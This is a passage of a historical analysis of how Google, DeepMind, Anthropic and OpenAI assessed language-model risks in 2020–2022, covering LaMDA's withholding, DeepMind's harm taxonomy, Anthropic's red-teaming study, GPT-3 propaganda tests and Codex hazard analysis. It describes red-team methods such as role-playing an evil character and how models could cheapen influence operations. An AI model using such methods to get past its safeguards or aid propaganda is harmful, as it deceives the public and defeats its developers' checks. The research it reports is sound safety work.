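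The Assistant team ran experiments with LaMDA, but executives would not allow a public demonstration. At least once, they said the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. When the two men prepared to leave, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked them to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded the company behind Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. "We'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup," Shazeer said later. He returned to Google to help lead work on its Gemini models and had moved to OpenAI by July 2026, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026).

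Lemoine says that Google also considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022 and decided against it when his views caused controversy inside the company. His is the only public account of this decision, and it gives him an important role. Google began a limited public trial of LaMDA later that year.

At a staff meeting in December 2022, after ChatGPT's release, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity with LaMDA. Pichai and Dean replied that Google had similar technology but more to lose from mistakes, because people trusted its answers, according to a CNBC article reposted by Newsio (2022). Dean said Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up. He added that language models made things up, and joked that one might tell a user that elephants lay the largest eggs. He was most concerned about false answers in search, and about bias,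 toxicity and safety in other products.

The same week, James Manyika, the Google executive responsible for technology and society, spoke publicly of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison, 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*). Dean told the staff meeting that Google did want to put language models into more prominent products. He said it had mostly used them "under the covers" until then, where users did not see them.

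### Why Google held back

Concern for the public was probably part of the reason Google held back its chatbots. It cited safety and bias when it withheld Meena in January 2020, nearly three years before it needed an excuse for trailing ChatGPT. It spent money on measuring LaMDA's faults and published poor results as well as good ones. Google also lost two leading researchers because it refused to release the chatbot. LaMDA's faults were real, since more than a quarter of its factual replies lacked support.

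Google's treatment of Gebru's paper fits this explanation badly. If Google had mainly been worried about the public, it would have had reason to welcome a summary of the dangers, or at least to ask for corrections. Instead, it tried to withdraw the paper or remove its name from it. Fear for its reputation explains both decisions, since an offensive chatbot and a critical paper could each embarrass the company. Dean himself gave reputation as a reason, and it was the main point of Gizmodo's report on the staff meeting, *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) traced large technology companies' nervousness to Tay.

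A company that fears for its reputation may also protect people, because a false medical answer hurts both the user and the brand. But it has most reason to prevent harms that make headlines and that people can trace to its product. A user's gradual dependence on a chatbot rarely makes headlines, and people can rarely trace it to the product. This may be why Google's researchers could name that risk in a paper while executives talked about false and offensive answers.

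Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google until 2022, denied that the company was being cautious. In *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, he said Google was unwilling to "undermine their existing revenue streams and business models". Search advertising brought in most of Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on links. Suleyman had inside knowledge, but he was running a competing AI company when he said this. He later became head of Microsoft's AI business and said on a podcast that LaMDA had been "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*.

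His explanation fits Google's refusal to release a public chatbot better than its other refusals. Letting a few researchers study LaMDA or giving a small demonstration of Meena would hardly have reduced advertising sales. The search business probably influenced those decisions more indirectly, by making Google's reputation so valuable. Current and former employees told The Wall Street Journal that executives worried about both the search business and the company's reputation.

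Google seems to have acted mostly out of fear for its reputation, though many of its researchers were sincerely concerned about harm. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Google had improved LaMDA over the years, but since December the competition had changed far more than the technology. The company said that it often reconsidered when to release products, and that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect because of the excitement about chatbots. Its models still invented facts, and its preview of Bard that month contained errors.

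## Catalogues of harm at DeepMind and Anthropic, 2021 to 2022

DeepMind drew up a list of 21 risks posed by any large language model while its sister company Google was deciding whether to let the public talk to LaMDA. It published the list in December 2021. Two months later, Anthropic argued that a developer could not know in advance everything a larger model would do. Anthropic also paid hundreds of people to attack its models and published their attempts in August 2022.

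### DeepMind's list

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) sorted the risks into six areas in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. All 23 authors listed DeepMind as an affiliation. They started work in autumn 2020, a few months after OpenAI published GPT-3, and finished in summer 2021. They collected risks from research on ethics, AI safety, linguistics, race and gender, and from news stories and civil society reports, then added some from their own experience. Their sources included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper behind the dispute at Google.

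For each risk, they explained how the harm could happen and gave whatever evidence they had. They labelled a risk "observed" if it was a well-documented problem that already needed a remedy, and "anticipated" if it needed more research to establish how likely it was and when it would matter.

| Area | An example from the paper | Observed risks | Anticipated risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | A model defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children | 4 | 0 |
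| Information hazards | A model gives out somebody's home address | 1 | 2 |
| Misinformation | A model tells a person with symptoms of an aneurysm that they are probably hungover | 3 | 0 |
| Malicious uses | A fraudster has a model pose as a relative to get someone's bank details | 0 | 4 |
| Human-computer interaction | A chatbot tells an anxious user that it is a qualified therapist | 1 | 2 |
| Automation, access and environment | Software replaces staff who answer customers' questions | 2 | 2 |

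Strong evidence supported some of the observed risks. In one study, GPT-3 completed an analogy about Muslims with "terrorist" in 23% of tests. A South Korean chatbot, Lee Luda, had disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data.

But Weidinger and colleagues did not apply the labels consistently. They counted the reinforcement of stereotypes by chatbots that present themselves as women as an observed risk, although most of their evidence came from voice assistants that did not use large language models. They counted disinformation as only anticipated, although they noted that bots had already flooded an American public consultation in 2017. They also counted the risk that a model would lead users to do something illegal or unethical as observed. Their evidence was that GPT-3 did badly on tests of moral judgement, which does not show that anyone had acted on its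 advice.

All four malicious uses had been anticipated but not observed. DeepMind had no customers for its language models, so it had little chance to see misuse firsthand. OpenAI had already stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, but did not say so publicly until March 2022.

In their section on misinformation, Weidinger and colleagues explained why honest users would also get false answers, which OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had not done. A model learns which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence may be untrue. Even a model trained only on true statements, such as "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", may assign a high probability to "Leila owns a cat". They concluded that making models larger would not fully solve the problem.

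They added that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to rely on it. A true answer can also do harm. If a user asks for the most reliable way to commit suicide, a model that answers correctly misses the chance to suggest a helpline. When medical practitioners tested a chatbot based on GPT-3, it had told a fictitious patient who asked about suicide, "I think you should".

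On fraud, they noted that scammers could already automate the first message, but a person had to take over once the victim replied. A language model might keep the conversation going long enough to pick out the most gullible victims. They ended the discussion with one sentence saying that people might cheat in an exam by passing off a model's work as their own, but like OpenAI's researchers, they did not examine cheating further.

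DeepMind's researchers considered mass unemployment relatively unlikely in the short to medium term. They were more concerned that language models would create a few well-paid jobs and many poorly paid ones, such as checking a model's output. Models might also undercut writers by producing close substitutes for their work without infringing copyright. The researchers expected running popular models to use more energy than training them, since Nvidia had estimated that running models took up 80% to 90% of machine-learning computing.

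They did not discuss the benefits of language models, the working conditions of the people who label training data, or dangers that depended on much more capable systems, such as superintelligence. They also expected that they had missed some risks that would become visible only with time.

### Over-trust in human-like systems

Weidinger and colleagues paid particular attention to chatbots and warned, as Google's LaMDA researchers did, that people may treat a fluent chatbot as a person even when they know it is a program. Users may credit it with empathy, sound judgement or a stable identity. The paper cited research in which people trusted information more when it came from a more human-like chatbot.

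They expected this to cause harm when people used a chatbot for something like psychotherapy or acted on its answers without checking them. They warned that people might confide in a chatbot because they did not fear its judgement, and that a company could then use what they revealed for surveillance or to build addictive products. They also warned, as Gebru and Mitchell did in 2022, that users might blame the chatbot instead of the company that made it.

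This was a fuller account of misplaced trust than OpenAI had published, but it was weaker on emotional attachment. Weidinger and colleagues mentioned that language models might enable new kinds of companionship software, but the psychological harm they named was users' disappointment when a chatbot didn't suit what they wanted. They came closer to describing dependence when they compared chatbots to video recommendation systems, which researchers had linked to excessive use. Google's LaMDA researchers named the risk of dependence directly the following month.

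They classified over-trust as an anticipated risk and said there was little research on how people behaved with powerful chatbots, partly because few researchers in that field had access to one. In DeepMind's announcement, *Language modelling at scale*, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) likewise acknowledged that existing tests could not properly assess what happens when a model states something false and people believe it.

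### The list and Gopher

DeepMind published the list on 8 December 2021, the same day as its paper on the unreleased model Gopher. A third paper described Retro, a system that looks up passages in a large database as it writes, so researchers can trace its output to a source.

DeepMind had no plans to sell Gopher, according to Kahn (2021), in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*. DeepMind's vice-president of research told him that selling it was "not the focus right now". DeepMind's own staff had asked for research on over-trust, but outsiders could not use Gopher for that research because DeepMind kept the model closed.

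The two papers differed in emphasis on who should prevent the harm. Import AI (2021), the newsletter of Anthropic's Jack Clark, quoted the Gopher researchers' view that many harms "may be better addressed downstream", meaning after initial training, for example through fine-tuning, monitoring, rules for particular products or a staged release. Weidinger and colleagues put more of the responsibility on the organisations that train the models, because few others had the access or skill to study them. The two positions are compatible if the same company trains the model and addresses harms downstream. But the Gopher researchers' approach also lets a company build the model first and deal with most of the harms later.

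### Anthropic's argument about prediction

A list like DeepMind's is most useful if developers know roughly what their next model will do. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that developers can predict how good a model will be overall but not which abilities it will have.

The predictable part comes from *scaling laws*. Researchers had found that a model's average error in guessing the next word falls very regularly as developers increase its size, its training data and the computing they use, provided they increase all three together. For size, the relationship has this form:

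error = a × N^(−b)

N is the number of parameters, and researchers estimate the constants a and b from models they have already trained. Each doubling of N multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b). If b were 0.07, for example, every doubling would cut the error by about 5%. A developer can therefore train several small models and estimate how well a much larger one will predict text before paying to train it.

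Particular abilities can appear much more suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the full 175-billion-parameter model was right 80% of the time. Tests of only the small versions would have given little reason to expect the full model to do arithmetic. The average error can still fall smoothly as models grow, because arithmetic makes up a tiny share of all text. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a particular day.

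DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Guessing would give a score of 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the full model scored 60%.

Part of the jump in arithmetic may come from how answers are scored, since an answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. This is 0.8% when p is 0.2, about 8% when p is 0.43, and about 80% when p is 0.93. A fairly steady improvement on single digits can therefore look like a new skill. This weakens the claim that such abilities are impossible to predict, but there is still a practical difficulty, because customers need the whole answer and a developer can track progress only on tasks it has thought to test.

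Anthropic's researchers gave their language models descriptions of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend, though they thought nobody should use a language model for this task. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a program built to predict reoffending.

The model was also biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for black defendants as for white defendants when the description mentioned race, and 1.5 times as often when it did not. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. A customer could have used Anthropic's model to judge defendants, although Anthropic had not built it for that purpose.

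Some harms grew predictably. The models produced steadily more toxic text as they got larger, so a developer could have expected the problem to get worse. Surprises were more likely with abilities and uses that nobody had measured.

### Why companies would release the models anyway

Ganguli and colleagues expected developers to build and release more of these models despite the uncertainty, mainly for financial reasons. Most research projects have uncertain costs and results, but scaling laws let a company estimate how much a better model will cost and how much it will improve. A search company, for instance, may not know which searches a larger model will help with, but it can be fairly confident that results will improve on average. Unpredictable harms are harder to include in such estimates.

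Developers also had scientific reasons to build large models, since researchers need such models to study them. A record-breaking model also brings prestige and helps a company recruit. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, companies in China, Israel, South Korea, Britain and the United States began announcing models of similar size. Training one cost millions of dollars and took rare engineering skills, and there were no agreed standards for releasing it safely. Ganguli and colleagues wrote, "We are, in a sense, building the plane as it is taking off."

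This account suited Anthropic, which was building large models itself. If companies are bound to release such models, one more careful developer seems to add little danger. OpenAI had argued similarly in its Charter that it needed to be at the forefront. Still, Anthropic had not yet released a chatbot, and the reasoning applied to it as much as to its rivals. The paper is good evidence that Anthropic's senior staff, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, understood by February 2022 that commercial pressure could lead companies to release models they did not fully understand.

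As remedies, they proposed that governments pay for computing so that universities could study large models. This would cost far less than a particle accelerator. They also proposed that companies give outsiders some power over release decisions, and that developers do more *red teaming*, which means trying to find a model's faults by making it behave badly.

### Anthropic's red teaming

Six months later, Anthropic published a large red-teaming study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected 38,961 attacks by 324 people in the United States, mostly recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They asked the attackers to talk to a chatbot and "make the AI behave badly". The attackers did not know which model they were talking to.

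At each turn the chatbot gave two replies, and the attacker chose the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a separate model that scored every reply for harmlessness, much as OpenAI had trained a reward model for InstructGPT. At the end of each conversation, the attacker rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers tested four types of chatbot, each in versions with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

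| Type of chatbot | How it worked | Harmlessness score as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Imitated one sample conversation | No clear trend |
| Prompted | Imitated 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | No clear trend |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies and showed the attacker the two with the best scores | No clear trend |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trained to write replies with high scores | Became harder to attack |

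The result for reinforcement learning was encouraging because it suggested that a larger model could be safer with the right training. But when the researchers used the attackers' own ratings instead, they found no clear trend with size for any type of model. Ganguli and colleagues also acknowledged that reinforcement learning had trained these chatbots to maximise the harmlessness score, which partly explained their good results on it.

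Chatbots that used rejection sampling resisted attacks best overall, though the researchers thought they often stayed harmless by being evasive. The prompted chatbots did no better than the plain ones. This surprised the researchers, because prompting had worked well in their earlier tests, which used fixed questions. People who could adapt their attacks found faults that those tests had missed.

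The researchers also found that people often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Three reviewers rated each of 1,000 conversations, and the researchers compared these ratings with the attacker's. Agreement among the four people was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the question was simplified to success or failure. Reported success rates for attacks on a company's model are therefore quite subjective.

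The reviewers labelled the same conversations by type of harm, using categories drawn partly from DeepMind's list. Discrimination and hate speech were among the most common types, but attackers had relatively more success with non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating. Reviewers often used the label "Other", which suggests that even a long list of harms leaves out much of what people will try.

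The attackers also missed things. None asked for malicious code, although Anthropic had trained the models partly on code. Anthropic's staff found that they could get offensive text by asking a chatbot to play an evil character, but the published collection did not include this attack. Most conversations lasted four turns or fewer, too short to show whether somebody would come to trust or depend on a chatbot over weeks.

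Anthropic published the attacks even though someone could use them to train a more harmful model. The researchers noted that companies have strong reasons to withhold such results, since the transcripts can be embarrassing. Publishing them anyway is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's concern was sincere.

### What other researchers believed

A survey from May and June 2022 shows how common such concerns were in the field. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports views on disputed questions among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that includes language models. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-written at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, and the paper analyses only their answers. They were about 5% of all the researchers who met that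 condition; 73% of them worked at universities and 22% in industry.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Automation could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
| Decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |
| It is unethical to build and release a system that people can easily use for harm | 59% |
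| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% |
| Future NLP research will be good for the world overall | 87% |

The percentages leave out people who did not take a side. The 36% called a catastrophe plausible, which is a much weaker claim than calling it likely, but some respondents said they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme than nuclear war. Nearly a quarter of respondents thought both that a catastrophe was plausible and that the research would do more good than harm.

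The survey is weaker evidence about the companies. Only about 70 respondents worked in industry, and the published results do not show how many of them built large models. Americans were overrepresented, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. Still, the survey shows that severe risk, a subject DeepMind had deliberately left mostly out of its list, was not a fringe topic among language researchers six months before ChatGPT.

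### Foresight or insurance

Critics could see DeepMind's list as a way of protecting the company. Kahn wrote that DeepMind had "tried to inoculate itself" against criticism of large language models by publishing its ethics research alongside Gopher. The list named 21 risks without saying how likely any of them was, so it could hardly be proved wrong. DeepMind could say it had warned of any harm that occurred, and few people would remember its warnings about harms that didn't.

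Weidinger and colleagues argued that a list of harms "supports the exercise of foresight" because people can act on problems they identify early. They wanted to divide a large subject into parts small enough to work on. They also thought developers needed the whole list, because fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, filters for abusive language wrongly flag African American English more often than other varieties of English. A team that measured only abuse would count such a filter as a success and might not notice that it was silencing people.

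This is a good case for making a list, and the quality of the explanations supports it. A company that wanted only to protect itself would not have needed to explain why a more accurate model might be more dangerous. Publishing the list also made it harder for DeepMind to claim later that nobody had foreseen the harms it described.

The list was much weaker, however, as a guide to decisions. Weidinger and colleagues did not rank the risks or estimate how many people each might affect. They left open how safe a model had to be before a company released it, and said that a wide range of people should help to decide. A manager could not have used the paper alone to decide whether to release Gopher. DeepMind kept the model closed, but this is little evidence that the list influenced the company, because DeepMind had no plans to sell Gopher anyway.

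## Research on disinformation, code and jobs, and shared rules for deployment, 2021 to 2022

DeepMind's list of risks did not indicate how likely each one was. In 2021 and 2022 other researchers, many of them at OpenAI or using its models, looked more closely at propaganda, computer code and jobs. Over the same period, companies began to agree on common rules for releasing language models.

### Georgetown's tests of GPT-3

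In May 2021 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a study of whether GPT-3 could write material for a disinformation campaign. Russia had needed hundreds of people for its campaign around the 2016 American election. The researchers, who had free access to GPT-3, tested it on six tasks common in such campaigns. They often tested it as part of a "human-machine team", in which a person wrote the prompts and then selected or edited the results.

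| Task | How GPT-3 did |
|---|---|
| Write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Very well, with little human help |
| Write a medium-length story from a headline | Well, and consistently after fine-tuning |
| Rewrite a news article with a different slant | Reasonably well, in a small test |
| Invent stories that could start a conspiracy theory | Imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory easily, but the effect on followers was unclear |
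| Write divisive messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups | Credible messages within minutes, with human help, but with stereotypes and racist language |
| Change readers' opinions | Changed some answers in a survey, with people choosing the messages |

GPT-3 tended to lose focus and take extreme positions, but CSET thought these faults mattered less to propagandists than to legitimate customers. Its researchers still expected campaigns to need people. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes their view that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA", the Russian organisation behind the 2016 campaign.

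Of the six tests, only the survey measured an effect on readers' opinions. Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, reports that 1,171 Americans read short messages for or against a policy and rated how convincing each one was. They rated the messages at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, and 70% of the time when a message matched their own opinion. After people read five messages against sanctions on China, the share who opposed sanctions was twice as high.

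That is a large effect, but a doubling can mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%, and only the second would create a majority. The survey also could not show whether people kept their new opinion the following week, or would have noticed the messages among hundreds of others on social media. Kreps and her colleagues had found no change in attitudes when they tested GPT-2's immigration stories. Many Americans probably had firmer opinions on immigration than on sanctions, which would make them harder to persuade.

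In a later experiment, researchers took six English-language propaganda articles from covert foreign campaigns and had GPT-3 write articles on the same subjects (Stanford HAI, 2024). *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3's articles persuaded Americans nearly as well as the originals from Iran and Russia. This result is stronger evidence than CSET's survey that a campaign could replace its writers with GPT-3, but it does not show that the original articles had much influence outside an experiment.

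CSET thought governments such as China's and Russia's could easily use a model like GPT-3, and could almost certainly find the computing power to train one, but it did not know whether they would choose to. It considered its results a low estimate, because real propagandists would have more resources and fewer scruples. Because GPT-3's writing was hard to tell from a person's, it advised platforms to look for the fake accounts that spread propaganda instead of trying to identify who wrote a given text.

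### The workshop of October 2021

In October 2021 OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of online platforms, invited 30 experts to a two-day workshop on language models and propaganda. The participants included Steven Adler and Miles Brundage of OpenAI, Connor Leahy of EleutherAI, and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired that February. Alex Newhouse, who had tested GPT-3 on extremist writing, also took part.

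Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) published the resulting report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Two of the six authors had worked on it for OpenAI. The group drew on the workshop and later research, and did not claim that the workshop's participants agreed with them.

They were highly confident that language models would be useful for influence operations, meaning covert or deceptive attempts to change people's opinions. They expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists and help firms that run campaigns for hire. Models might hold persuasive conversations with one person at a time. They might also make campaigns harder to detect, because platforms often caught fake accounts by noticing that they posted the same words.

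Some evidence came from real settings. In 2019 a medical student at Harvard used GPT-2 to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health insurance programme and submitted them as if they came from ordinary citizens. Volunteers could not tell them from human comments. In another experiment, researchers sent 7,132 state legislators more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. The legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often on some subjects, and on others the researchers detected no difference.

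Participants in the 2020 workshop on GPT-3 had wanted somebody to find out whether models really made propaganda cheaper. Goldstein and colleagues offered a rough calculation. Suppose a writer earns w an hour and writes H posts an hour, so each post costs w ÷ H. With a model, a person still has to read the drafts and reject the bad ones. If a reviewer on the same wage reads R drafts an hour, a fraction p of them are usable, and each draft costs c to generate, then each usable post costs:

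(w ÷ R + c) ÷ p

When c is close to zero, the model is cheaper if R ÷ H is greater than 1 ÷ p. For example, a writer who earns $20 an hour and writes ten posts an hour costs $2 a post. A reviewer who earns the same wage, reads 100 drafts an hour and keeps 20% of them produces 20 posts an hour, at $1 each. If only 5% of the drafts were usable, each post would cost $4, and hiring the writer would be cheaper. Goldstein and colleagues thought existing models were probably already good enough to save money on some crude campaigns.

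The calculation covers only the cost of writing, and a campaign also has to reach people and change their minds. One study of American Twitter users in late 2017 found that contact with Russian propaganda accounts had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. But a 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans believed the American government had created HIV in a laboratory. The Soviet Union had spread that story in the 1980s, though some of these people might have believed it without the Soviet campaign. Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged that the effects of propaganda are usually hard to measure. They also suggested that better models might bring propagandists diminishing returns, since many campaigns depend on a flood of short posts.

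*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* left open when easy tools for generating text would become available to everyone. According to the report, such tools would bring in propagandists without technical skills, just as fake profile photographs became common in influence operations after websites made them easy to produce. Its table of conditions in 2022 said there were "no free online tools to generate arbitrary state-of-the-art text at scale", and listed a leading model with a simple interface that anyone could use for free as a possible change. ChatGPT already came close to this when the report appeared. Revisions continued after ChatGPT's release, since the report cites a news story from 15 December 2022, but the table stayed the same.

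OpenAI's researchers had helped identify the risk that a free, simple tool could increase propaganda before the company released ChatGPT, which was such a tool. The report does not show whether the people who decided to release ChatGPT had discussed this risk.

Goldstein and colleagues sorted possible remedies by the stage at which each could interrupt a campaign:

| Stage | Example of a remedy | Main weakness |
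|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Train it on specially marked data so that its text is easier to detect | May not work for text, and is easy to get around |
| Getting access to it | Developers tighten their rules on use | Developers must coordinate, and honest users may suffer |
| Spreading the text | Platforms make users prove that they are human | Determined operators can often cheat the tests |
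| Influencing readers | Schools and other institutions teach people to judge what they read | People may also lose trust in honest sources |

They judged each remedy by whether it was technically possible, whether the necessary organisations would adopt it, what damage it might do and how much it would help. Some remedies could backfire. A model that made fewer false statements might be more persuasive, because successful propaganda often starts from something true. Rules on access would be hard to apply because politicians increasingly hired marketing firms to run their campaigns, and those firms had legitimate reasons to use a model.

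They wrote that not building large language models was the most reliable remedy, but that a complete halt was extremely unlikely. They did not expect any reasonable combination of remedies to stop propagandists from using the models, and did not recommend a particular one.

### Codex and computer code

OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning GPT models on public code from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. Codex powered Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub and OpenAI launched Copilot in June 2021, a month before OpenAI published its analysis of the risks, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI warns AI behind GitHub's Copilot may be susceptible to bias*. Some of the findings came from OpenAI's work to prepare Codex for release, so it had been studying the risks before it published the analysis.

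In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) put over-reliance first among the risks. Codex could suggest code that looked right but didn't do what the programmer wanted, and beginners were the least likely to notice. The researchers expected that keeping people alert would become harder as the models improved.

In one experiment, researchers used 158 short programming problems and wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 of them. Before giving Codex a problem, they showed it three solved examples, either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the wrong examples, although it could do better. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little, and the gap between results after correct and wrong examples was wider in larger models. Codex had learned to continue the text it was given, so it would tend to add more mistakes to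 the work of a programmer who had already made some.

To test security, the researchers also asked Codex to set up encryption and collected about 30,000 answers. A significant share used settings that experts consider clearly unsafe, such as keys that were too short. Larger models did not reliably do better. Codex also reproduced crude social categories. When the researchers typed the start of a function for classifying race, some of its suggestions allowed only "white", "black" or "none".

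OpenAI's researchers concluded that Codex did not make it materially easier to write malicious software. Codex struggled to write several common kinds of attack, though it could easily write code to encrypt every file in a folder, which is one component of ransomware. Even simple existing tools were better at finding security flaws. But the researchers expected sufficiently capable models to excel at finding the subtler flaws those tools missed, as Claude Mythos Preview did by 2026.

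### How a hazard analysis works

In July 2022 Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, explained the method behind OpenAI's assessment of Codex. Heidy Khlaaf, who later criticised Anthropic's change to its safety principles, had done the work while at OpenAI. Engineers use hazard analysis for systems whose failure could kill people, and the researchers adapted part of a scheme from the US Department of Defense. The analysis had five main steps:

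1. Test what the model can do. Engineers usually know this about a machine before they assess its risks, but nobody fully knew it about Codex.
2. List where hazards could come from, such as the model's uses, its design, legal problems and its economic effects.
3. For each hazard, describe what could trigger it and who would suffer.
4. Rate how severe the harm would be, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), and how likely it is, from A (frequent) to E (improbable).
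5. Choose safeguards, rate the hazard again, and decide how to check that the safeguards work.

The two ratings determine what the company should do:

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
| 2: critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
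| 3: major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
| 4: minor | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means that the company must stop operations and fix the problem immediately. "Undesirable" means that senior managers decide whether to accept the risk.

One hazard in the analysis was that Codex would make a programmer's mistakes worse. In this scenario, a programmer using Copilot to improve some software gives it code that contains a bug. Copilot adds more faulty code, the programmer accepts it, and the software exposes its users' private data to attackers. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 2B, meaning critical in severity and probable in likelihood, which is an unacceptable risk.

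They then listed safeguards: programs that check code for known security faults could catch some of the bad suggestions, further training could block malicious ones, and documentation could warn programmers about Codex's limits. Assuming these were in place, they lowered the rating to 2C, which meant that the harm would be just as severe but only occasional, and that senior managers could decide to accept the risk. To check the safeguards, the researchers proposed red teaming and having people evaluate the model's suggestions.

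This is more useful than DeepMind's list for making decisions, because it shows managers which risks should stop a product. The weak point is the change from B to C. Khlaaf and colleagues admitted that they often lacked the data to calculate probabilities, and that how much each safeguard would help was "still an open question". The new rating was therefore a judgement, and a company that wanted to release a product would have a reason to judge optimistically.

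The OpenAI researchers also intended their definitions of harm as a basis for safety work on all language models, not only those that write code. Four months before ChatGPT, they put psychological harm to users in the same category as physical injury, and listed "encouraging suicide in a therapy setting, or feeding addictive behaviors" as examples of direct harm. They did not discuss emotional attachment or estimate how often a chatbot might encourage suicide or feed addiction.

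### Jobs

Chen and colleagues expected Codex to have only a limited effect on the cost of software at first, because programmers also spend time talking to colleagues, planning and updating old systems. They thought better tools might later displace some programmers, or simply make them more productive. The tools might also produce a lot of sloppy code, and checking it could take other people as much time as the tools had saved. Codex did well on problems like those in job interviews, so employers might have to change how they hired. They called this analysis highly preliminary and meant it mainly to encourage further work.

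OpenAI followed up on 3 March 2022 with a research plan and an invitation to outside economists. OpenAI (2022) said measuring its models' economic effects was "essential to making smarter development and deployment decisions". *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models* (Manning, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) proposed using Codex to study productivity, employment, skills, competition between firms, consumer prices and inequality. Codex was a sensible place to start because people were already using it at work, and researchers could later apply the same methods to other models.

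Little of this evidence existed when ChatGPT appeared less than nine months later. Brookings' *How AI-powered software development may affect labor markets* describes a 2022 experiment by Vaithilingam and colleagues in which each participant completed one programming task with Copilot and another without it. Copilot made no statistically significant difference to how long they took, although they preferred to use it. Some had trouble understanding and correcting its suggestions. The early results on speed conflicted, because Peng and colleagues did find a difference in an experiment they published in 2023.

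Neither result could show whether companies would hire fewer programmers, which depends partly on how much more software people want when it becomes cheaper. Studies of Codex also could not show how a general chatbot would affect the writers, translators and customer service staff who might compete with it. OpenAI had asked good questions about jobs, but it released ChatGPT before it had answered most of them.

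### Publication guidance and shared rules

The Partnership on AI, the industry body that had discussed publication norms with OpenAI in 2019, published its own guidance on 6 May 2021. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* made two recommendations to each of three groups. Individual researchers should disclose more about their work and talk openly about its possible consequences. Heads of laboratories should review those consequences earlier and praise researchers who point out harmful ones. Conferences and journals should consider possible harm when they review papers and set up a separate process for risky ones.

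The guidance was voluntary and concerned research papers. It might have helped with GPT-2, where the dispute was over what to publish. By 2021 OpenAI was selling access to its models, and conference reviewers had no say over who could buy it.

On 2 June 2022, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs issued recommendations for companies that offer access to language models. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) divides them into three groups.

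The first group of recommendations is about deliberate misuse. Developers should publish rules that forbid material harm, for example through spam, fraud or fake grassroots campaigns, and that prohibit high-risk uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics. They should enforce these rules with measures such as usage limits, content filters, monitoring and approval of applications before launch. OpenAI was already doing all of this when it recommended these measures to others.

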